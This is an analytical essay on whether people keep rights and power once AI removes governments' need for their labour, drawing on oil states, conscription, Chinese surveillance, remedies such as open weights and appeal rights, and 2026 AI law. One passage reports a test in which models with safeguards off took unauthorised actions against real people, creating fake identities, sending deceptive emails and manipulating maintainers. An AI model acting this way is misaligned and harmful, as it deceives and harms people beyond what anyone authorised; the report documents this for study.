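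Rulers with similar oil wealth can treat their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year. Each country was ruled by a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil build welfare states when they face a serious threat of revolt, and Oman's sultan fought a long rebellion in the south in the 1970s. So a ruler who doesn't need his people's labour can still treat them well, as long as he fears them. But Drago and Laine argue that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could remove that fear.

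Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its state oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion in early 2025, or over $300,000 for every Norwegian, and the country is still one of the most democratic in the world. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials and an active press when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. In a 2019 study, Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not.

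Norway's government receives an enormous income that doesn't come from its citizens' work and still answers to them, but it also still needs them. Oil provides only about 30% of state revenue, by Drago and Laine's figures. Most adults have jobs, and many belong to unions that could stop the oil platforms. The country also drafts young men and women into its army. Norwegians have kept every form of leverage that AI is supposed to remove, so their experience is better evidence about the effects of sudden wealth than about what happens when a government stops needing its people.

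### The end of the mass army

Rich countries have already stopped needing military service from most of their citizens. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) examined whether technology or political ideas explained the size of armies. They measured how many people 13 great powers put into uniform between 1600 and 2000, using 443 observations, each covering one country at war in one year.

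Before the railway, soldiers had to live largely off the land they marched through, and an army of millions would soon have starved. France made the first major use of railways in war in 1859. After that, wartime armies were about two million larger on average, and the share of the population in the armed forces rose by about 2 percentage points. The average share in the eighteenth century had been 1.6%. There was no similar jump after the French Revolution, although many historians credit it with inventing the mass army. When Onorato and colleagues accounted for the length of each country's railways, the jump in army size after 1859 almost disappeared, which suggests that railways were the main cause.

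After 1970 the share of the population under arms fell again, also by about 2 percentage points. Onorato and colleagues attribute this to precise long-range weapons, which let a few specialists do what once took a division. They are more cautious about this result because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and many other things changed as cruise missiles arrived.

The study is about the size of armies, but it bears on rights because governments have sometimes extended the vote to people they needed as soldiers. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 in 1918. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18, partly because people found it unfair to draft men who could not vote. It ended the draft two years later, but 18-year-olds still have the vote.

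This is good evidence that a right can outlast the leverage that helped to win it. The economic gains may have been less durable. Onorato and colleagues cite research that links the mass wars of the twentieth century to steeper taxes on the rich and a sharp fall in the share of income going to top earners. Once mass armies were gone, taxes on high incomes fell. In the United States, the top rate of federal income tax dropped from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988. Many other things changed in those years, so the end of conscription can explain at most part of this drop. But it fits the idea that people who lose leverage lose some of their share of income before they lose rights.

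People also lost only part of their leverage when mass conscription ended. Governments that no longer drafted young people still needed them as workers and taxpayers, and they still needed human soldiers, though fewer than before. The history of the mass army doesn't show what happens when all these needs end at once.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

People who can't strike might still hold mass protests. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether AI makes this harder, using data from China that mostly ended by 2020. They combined 9,267 news reports of protests, demands and threats with government purchasing records, including about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI.

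Beraja and colleagues first found that local police bought more facial recognition after unrest, mainly in the next three months. This alone couldn't show whether the technology reduced unrest, because the places that bought the most also had the most unrest. So they compared the effect of weather, which influences how much people protest but which police can't control. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest where police had already built up more facial recognition than where they had less. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so the result probably isn't explained by richer or more modern places being calmer.

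Police forces that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers, and more of those they hired went into skilled desk jobs. This is a small version of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because a government that needs fewer officers has fewer people who could refuse its orders. Two years after their first contract from a police force in a place with recent unrest, facial recognition companies were producing about 49% more software, including products for ordinary commercial customers. Spending on repression therefore helped to pay for better AI, which governments could use to repress people further.

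Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their result is about whether protests happen, and a government can be unresponsive for many reasons other than surveillance. In another paper from 2023, the same economists found that China sells facial-recognition AI disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, especially when those countries have unrest at home.

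In November 2022, after a fatal fire in Ürümqi, people in many Chinese cities protested against the government's strict Covid controls, despite some of the densest surveillance in the world. The police used phone data and cameras to find many of the protesters afterwards, but the government dropped most of the controls within two weeks. The protests were probably only one reason, since the virus was already spreading out of control and the economy was suffering. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, has counted thousands of protests in China since then, many by workers demanding unpaid wages or by people whose homes developers never finished. Facial recognition seems to make protest rarer and riskier without ending it. Systems that could read every message and predict who will organise the next march might suppress more of it, but nobody has tested them the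 way Beraja and colleagues tested cameras.

### Rights without economic leverage

Hundreds of millions of people already have rights although nobody needs their labour. Retired people in rich democracies receive pensions and health care, own houses and win lawsuits. Politicians need their votes as much as those of workers, and retired people are often among the most powerful voters. Since 2011, British governments of different parties have promised to raise the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5%, and have almost always done so.

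Courts and property can protect people in the same way. A court enforces a contract whether or not the plaintiff has a job, and someone who owns shares in an AI company benefits from automation. Habit matters too, because most officials follow the law without thinking about whether citizens could punish them for breaking it, and most citizens expect officials to follow it. These habits took generations to form and might last for generations after the original reasons for them have gone.

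The question is whether people without economic leverage would still be safe if nobody else had it either. Workers have reason to defend the old and the disabled, because they have parents, expect to grow old themselves, and could be disabled by an accident. A government that abolished pensions would anger everyone who hoped to draw one.

Disabled Americans won one of their most important victories with help from allies. In April 1977 more than a hundred of them occupied a federal office in San Francisco for nearly four weeks, until the government signed rules against discrimination in programmes it funded. They had no labour to withhold from the officials they were opposing. They won mainly through courage and publicity, but the Black Panthers also brought them hot meals, and a machinists' union helped their delegation in Washington.

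The Nazi murder of disabled people suggests that when a government does not need a group's labour, the group's safety can depend on whether other people know what is happening and whether the government needs those people. From 1939 the Nazi government secretly murdered disabled people in institutions, who could neither work for it nor resist it. It had gassed about 70,000 by August 1941, when the Catholic bishop Clemens August von Galen condemned the killings in a sermon that spread across Germany. Hitler stopped the gassings three weeks later. Historians disagree about how much the sermon had to do with it, but the regime was at war and worried about the morale of Catholics, whose sons it needed at the front. It soon resumed the murders less visibly, by starvation and drugs.

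Votes also depend on other people's cooperation. A president who loses an election leaves office partly because officials, soldiers and judges would stop obeying him if he stayed. If AI systems loyal to him personally had replaced them, he could ignore the result. If the systems instead followed the constitution and helped to remove him, voting might work as well as it does now, even in a country where nobody had a job.

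Retired people show that individuals can lose economic leverage without losing their rights, and the voting age shows that a right can outlast one of the reasons for granting it. But no society has had its whole population lose economic leverage at once, so these cases don't settle whether rights would survive that. Protections are most likely to last if officials can't remove them without someone else's agreement, and least likely if they rest only on custom.

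### How much of this is still a forecast

For now, governments and companies need people. In early 2025, Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American output at around 60%, about where it had been for more than a century. Consumer spending made up around 70% of output, and most consumers get their money from work. AI could take many jobs from one group, such as young programmers, without changing these shares much, because employers would still need other workers and the state could still tax their wages.

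Even a falling labour share would not prove that everyone had lost leverage, because a few workers, like the technicians in the automated port example, could have more than before. Unemployment is a worse guide because it rises in every recession.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. By their figures, corporate taxes provided about 12% of the average OECD member's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Most OECD members are rich democracies, and no rich democracy yet depends on AI companies nearly as much as Saudi Arabia depends on oil. The intelligence curse therefore remains a prediction about what governments would do if they became that dependent.

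## Whether shared benefits, wider access or legal limits prevent domination

A government that no longer needed its citizens' labour could still tax AI companies and give everyone a comfortable income. Nobody would be poor, but people might all depend on whoever made the payments. Other proposals would give people shares in AI companies, their own copies of models, or a right to appeal before a supplier cuts them off. Which of these is worth pursuing depends partly on whether people need only to have enough or also need equal standing.

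### Having enough and standing as equals

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987) that everyone should have enough, and that economic equality doesn't matter in itself. He imagined ten people who each need five units of some resource to survive, when only forty units exist. All ten die if they share equally, because each gets only four units, but eight can live if they get five units each. Frankfurt meant more by "enough" than survival. A person has enough money if she is content with what she has, or could reasonably be. On this view, the owners of an AI company could be a million times richer than everyone else without wronging anyone, provided everyone else had enough.

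Elizabeth Anderson, in "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), calls her theory "fundamentally concerned with the relationships within which goods are distributed" (quoted in Diethelm's master's thesis). She thinks people are entitled to whatever they need to escape oppressive relationships and to take part in democracy as equals. Flanigan explains in *Social Equality* that philosophers who share this view support redistribution only where unequal resources would undermine people's equal status. Anderson can therefore accept large differences in income, as long as the rich can't use their money to rule over others.

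Suppose AI companies pay every resident of a country $60,000 a year, and their directors can end the payments at any board meeting. Everyone has enough this year, but Frankfurt could still object that people who might lose their whole income next month have no good reason to be content. His objection is about risk, so it would weaken if the directors were so dependable that nobody expected the payments to stop. Anderson's objection would remain, because however kind the directors were, newspaper editors would hesitate to print stories about them and voters would hesitate to tax them.

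Suppose the same income is a legal right. The companies pay a tax, a court can order the treasury to pay anyone it has missed, and only a referendum can lower the amount. Frankfurt would have little to object to. Anderson would welcome the change, because the directors could no longer threaten anyone's income. But if their companies also ran the country's hospitals and schools on AI systems that they could withdraw, a resident with $60,000 in the bank would still depend on them for medical care and schooling she couldn't buy elsewhere.

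Frankfurt saw part of this problem in *On Inequality* (2015), where he accepted that very rich people may gain improper influence over elections and regulators, and thought the law should prevent it. Anderson's standard is still the better test for domination, since a large enough payment could satisfy Frankfurt's without changing who holds power. But Frankfurt's standard still matters, because a good appeals procedure does little for someone who can't afford food.

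### Cash and the Windfall Clause

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016, when oil revenue was low, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year because the dividend was part of the ordinary budget. The dividend became a central issue in the 2018 election for governor, which Mike Dunleavy won after promising full payments. Legislators have still mostly paid less than the old formula would give.

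So Alaska's dividend was less secure than it looked. But Alaskans could at least vote against the people who cut it, unlike a Kenyan who received a similar payment from an American company.

The best-known plan for sharing AI profits more widely is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. A company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous. The promise costs little to make, because few companies expect to earn that much, and a company that signed a binding contract couldn't simply back out once it had the money.

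Even a large windfall might amount to little per person. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company has promised to share 20% of any profit above 1% of that, or $1.2 trillion. If it makes a profit of $3.2 trillion, many times more than any company ever has, it owes 20% of $2 trillion, or $400 billion. Shared among eight billion people, that is $50 each. It would help someone who lives on $3 a day, but it wouldn't pay for an alternative to the company's AI.

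Wiaterek and Snoeij worry in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that sharing AI's benefits can deepen poorer countries' dependence. They expect the United States and China to use benefit-sharing to win allies, as both countries do with foreign aid. They also point out that earlier promises to share benefits rarely changed who had power. For example, poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research without getting a fair share of the resulting pandemic products.

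Indonesia got something in return only after it refused to cooperate. In 2007 it stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) because companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Four years later, the organisation's members agreed on a system under which vaccine makers set aside part of their production for the WHO. Wiaterek and Snoeij hope that India, OpenAI's second-largest market, could bargain in a similar way for AI. But few poor countries have a market that size, and none has a resource comparable to Indonesia's virus samples that AI developers can't get elsewhere.

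In Lovett's terms, cash mainly reduces dependence, and only where it can buy a substitute. Someone with a secure income can leave a bad employer or landlord, but not the only company that sells a vital AI system. Cash also barely changes the imbalance of power between that person and the company. A contract or law can make the payer's power over the money less arbitrary, but only if someone can enforce it. If a company promises its windfall to a foundation, the foundation can sue for the money, while the poor have to hope that the foundation's trustees will choose them.

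### Shared ownership

Owning part of an AI company is usually safer than receiving a payment from one, since most legal systems make it harder to take someone's property than to cut a budget. But shares don't always bring control. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has a majority of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. If a fund gave every citizen ordinary Meta shares, they would receive an income but have almost no say in whose accounts Meta closed.

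A public fund with a majority of the votes could make the company publish its reasons for closing accounts and submit to outside review, which would make the company's power less arbitrary. But the fund's managers would cast the votes, so citizens would also need some way to control the managers.

Public ownership of American AI developers could reduce domination within the United States but leave foreign customers more exposed to it. In June 2026, Anthropic had its own reasons to press the US government to restore access to its models, and foreign users benefited. If the government owned a controlling stake in every American developer, no independent company would be left to press it for access.

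### Guaranteed access

A government could guarantee everyone the use of AI instead of sharing the profits. Sharp and colleagues discuss universal basic agency, which treats AI agents as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something that helps people whatever their aims in life. On this view, justice requires that every citizen can use an agent good enough to be helpful, even if some people have better agents or more of them.

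Sharp and colleagues leave open whether governments should offer their own agents or subsidise private ones. A subsidy pays for the subscription but leaves the company free to cancel it. A public agent ends the company's power over the user but gives the government more power over them. Officials might be able to read everything people asked it, and a minister could deny his critics access. They also warn that a government that relies on one supplier could lock itself in and weaken competition.

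A legal guarantee of service matters more than who provides it. Since 1999, the law has barred water companies in England and Wales from disconnecting homes over unpaid bills. The companies are private, most households have no other supplier, and the companies can still sue for the debt, but households don't have to please them to keep their water. A similar law for essential AI services would leave people just as dependent on the providers but remove much of the danger of that dependence.

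### Rival suppliers and easy switching

Competition protects customers only if they can leave. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, a review of research on human rights in the European Union, points out that several AI products may all rely on the same cloud company or chip supplier. A customer who switches between them may still depend on that same company. He also calls a right to take one's data to a rival "largely formal" if the formats don't match or the transfer costs too much.

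He recommends that public bodies use their buying power. Before a ministry signs a contract, it could insist on documented interfaces, records it can export, a plan for keeping the service running and a realistic way out. Other customers could then benefit from the same features.

These measures help most where a good alternative already exists. The firm in the earlier example uses an AI service worth 100 a month and pays 20 to switch. If the next best service is worth 90, leaving costs the firm 30 in the first month. Rules that halve the switching cost reduce that loss to 20, a third less. If the next best service is worth only 20, the same rules reduce the loss from 100 to 90, a tenth less. Portability also offers no protection from a government that controls every supplier.

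### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights is the only one of these remedies that is hard to reverse. The developer can stop publishing new models, but it can't delete the copies on other people's machines, and no government could find them all.

Users of a published model still need chips, electricity and people who know how to run it. Sharp and colleagues observe that these become the new obstacles once a model is published, which favours users who already have resources. Many users would run the model on rented servers, so they would depend on a cloud company instead of a developer. That is often an improvement, because servers are easier to replace than a frontier model. Marciniak supports public computing centres for universities, small firms and regulators, which would help those that can't afford their own machines.

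Open-weight models also give customers who never use them a better bargaining position. A supplier that treats its customers badly is more likely to lose them if a free model is nearly as good. This protection weakens as free models fall further behind, and they are probably furthest behind in cybersecurity.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

Hamilton argues that protecting people from domination requires giving them ways to hold more powerful parties to account. For AI, the most direct way would be a legal duty to warn users before cutting off their access, explain why, and allow an independent review of the decision.

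Users had almost no warning of Fable's suspension in June. Willison (2026) still had access at 9:01 p.m. New York time, after Anthropic had announced the suspension, but a script he was running lost access at 9:59.

American welfare law offers a useful model for legal limits. New York used to stop a family's benefits before holding a full hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, because a family with no other income might have nothing to live on while it waited. Officials had to give their reasons, and whoever decided the case could not have made the original decision. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court allowed the government to stop disability payments before a full hearing. It weighed how much the person would lose, how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake, and what a better procedure would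 cost the government.

By the same reasoning, whether AI users get a hearing before or after losing access would depend on their situation. A hospital that needs an AI system to treat patients should have a hearing before it loses the system. If a developer catches someone using its model to break into a bank, it should close the account at once and review the decision within days.

The EU's Digital Services Act already imposes such duties. An online platform that suspends a user's account for breaking its rules must tell her why and let her complain. Marciniak would also require an identifiable human decision-maker for every AI-supported decision, and would give everyone affected access to the relevant evidence. Otherwise the developer, the cloud company and the firm that uses the system can each blame the others.

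Workers have won similar protections without new laws. After a strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America obtained a contract under which studios can't require its members to use AI. The writers could win this because the studios needed them, so people whose labour nobody needs would have to rely on legislation.

Foreigners may be unable to use the procedure against the US government. The US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution. If the government ordered Anthropic to cut off a bank in Lisbon, the bank could have a right to reasons from Anthropic but not from the government, unless Congress or a treaty gave it one.

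### The remedies compared

The table shows how each remedy would change Lovett's three conditions for domination.

| Remedy | Dependence | Imbalance of power | Arbitrary power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash that the payer can stop | Falls towards employers, rises towards the payer | Little change | No change |
| Cash secured by law, or an enforceable Windfall Clause | Falls where money can buy a substitute | Little change | Falls over the payments, but not over access to AI |
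| Shares without votes | Falls where money can buy a substitute | Little change | No change |
| Shares with a majority of the votes | Falls where money can buy a substitute | Falls for the owners as a group | Can fall for the owners, but may rise for foreign customers |
| Public AI service | Shifts from companies to the government | Shifts from companies to the government | Falls only if the law guarantees the service |
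| Several suppliers and easy switching | Falls towards each supplier, but not towards a government that controls them all | Falls somewhat | No change |
| Open-weight release | Falls for those with chips and skills | Falls somewhat | Almost disappears over copies people already have |
| Notice, reasons and appeal | No change | Little change | Falls for those who can use the procedure |

Of these remedies, sharing money does the least to limit arbitrary power over access, although it may help poor people the most. Open weights and legal duties work well together because they fail in different circumstances. People who have downloaded a model can still run it if the courts stop protecting them, and a right of appeal helps a small clinic that could never run its own server.

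A government could require both for most AI systems. For the most dangerous ones, publishing the weights might do more harm than good.

### The case for restricting access

Some AI models can help people attack computer networks, and future ones may help people make biological weapons. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key cyber safeguards switched off. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, against real people and organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. They created fake identities on the software platform GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software. These results suggest that much depends on safeguards, which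 a criminal who downloaded such a model could remove before asking it to do far more harmful things.

Wide release is dangerous even if almost every user is honest. Suppose one user in a million would attempt a major attack each year, and 1% of attempts would succeed. If 100 million people could use the model, about 100 would try each year, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If only 1,000 organisations could use it, the annual chance would be about one in 100,000, even if the developer had picked them at random.

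Developers have responded by restricting particular uses rather than whole models. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, while everyone could use Fable, the same model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach what it calls "Critical" cyber capability. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber functions, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Most customers lose little from such limits, and security teams can find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

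Restricting access can also protect people from domination. If anyone could release a deadly virus and nobody could stop them, every person would be at the mercy of strangers. Equal access would not help, just as being equally armed does not protect two gunslingers from each other in a place without law. Gädeke might call this danger rather than domination, since the strangers' power wouldn't rest on any lasting social position, but that distinction would not make people any safer.

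The case for restricting access is weaker where attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. A restriction then delays them only for the months until an open-weight model catches up. The delay may still help if defenders use it. Large banks and software companies probably will, because they can pass the vetting and have staff to act on what the model finds. A small hospital may be unable to pass the vetting and lack such staff, so it could face better-equipped attackers later without having benefited from the delay. Both companies' restrictions seem justified on the public evidence, but that depends on defenders outside the first group getting access fairly soon.

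### What would make a restriction accountable

Marciniak thinks dependence on a private provider threatens people's rights most when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get an effective review of them. When Anthropic or a government restricts a dangerous model, it can do little about the first two conditions. The most capable cyber model is valuable to anyone who defends a network, and it is hard to replace for as long as it is the best. But Anthropic or a government can explain its decisions and let someone else review them without making the model less secure.

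The US government's system for reviewing frontier models is an example to avoid, because its rules are secret and its key terms are unclear. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for examining these models before release. By August they had agreed one with leading AI companies, and Nolan reports that the administration did not plan to publish it. Developers can submit a closed model for up to 30 days before release. The public doesn't know which models the framework covers, what the thresholds are, or which "trusted partners" get early access. The president's order allows officials to classify the test that decides which models count, and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. A source told Nolan that the terms "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk" had no clear definition.

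This is close to what Lovett means by arbitrary power, because the people affected can't know the rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. Supporters could fairly answer that companies take part voluntarily, and that publishing exact thresholds would reveal to hostile states what officials worry about. But officials could publish the categories of danger, the criteria for trusted partners and the time limit for each decision while keeping the test questions secret. Developers of open-weight models, which the framework appears to leave out, fear that customers will prefer products that seem to have government approval, but they can hardly judge how serious that problem is without seeing the rules.

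Courts have ways to review decisions that rest on secret evidence. In some British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the evidence and argues on behalf of the person it concerns. The advocate usually can't discuss the evidence with that person, which makes it hard to rebut. Even so, a foreign customer whom the government had cut off from AI would be much better off with a special advocate than without one.

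Accountability also requires a fair criterion for access. If officials fear that criminals will misuse a model, they should ask how each applicant will use and protect it. Nationality is a poor substitute for most purposes. A company that vets its own customers also needs an outside check, because it could reject a competitor or critic and call this a security decision. A restriction should end on a fixed date unless officials can justify it again, because a model that is uniquely dangerous now may be ordinary within a year.

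A country's citizens could also control such rules, as Pettit's later view requires, by electing representatives who can change the criteria. Nobody has yet found a good way to give foreigners similar control.

### What current law covers

The European Union has the strongest powers over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and restrict access to them. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit is small for the task, with 36 people days before the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

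These rules cover what providers disclose and how safe their models are. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. None of this obliges them to keep serving a customer. The Commission can also restrict a model, which makes it one more authority that can take the model away from users. Its power is much less arbitrary than the American order of June, because the AI Act generally requires it to state its grounds and hear the provider first, except in urgent cases. But this right to a hearing does not extend to customers, such as a hospital that uses the model.

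The Commission has cautiously begun to use its powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. In an open letter, also about safety, campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to go further, including with fines and removal from the market if necessary. They complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, which the EU can't yet verify.

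Europeans have some rights against others who use AI. A ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent began to apply on 2 December. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) notes that individuals can complain to the authorities or go straight to court. From December 2027, certain organisations must assess how high-risk AI affects people's fundamental rights before using it in areas such as public services and credit. A company that loses its AI supplier has no comparable rights under these rules and has to rely on its contract.

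The EU law that comes closest to regulating access is the Data Act, which is not specific to AI. It began to apply in September 2025 and requires cloud companies to remove obstacles that stop customers from moving to a rival, but it doesn't give customers a right to keep using a company's services.

American rules are narrower. Illinois has gone further than most states with SB 315, which requires safety audits of AI developers. These audits may reveal that a company's precautions are poor, but they don't test whether the company treats its customers fairly.

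Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but a signatory could ignore it without breaking the law, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

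CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. These dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but they don't affect whom it may refuse to serve, or how.

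The Accord could even make joint domination a little easier. Its signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Companies that meet often to discuss safety will find it easier to agree on other things, such as which customers they will all refuse to supply, and competition protects customers only while the companies act separately. There is no evidence that they have made such agreements, and it is reasonable for competitors to agree on safety standards.

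Congress may pass something stronger. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, and a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act was already before Congress. Nolan quotes one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, arguing that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Such oversight could make the government's power over AI models less arbitrary. But the provisions Crowell & Moring lists cover risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation, so customers who lose access might still have no right to a reason or an appeal.
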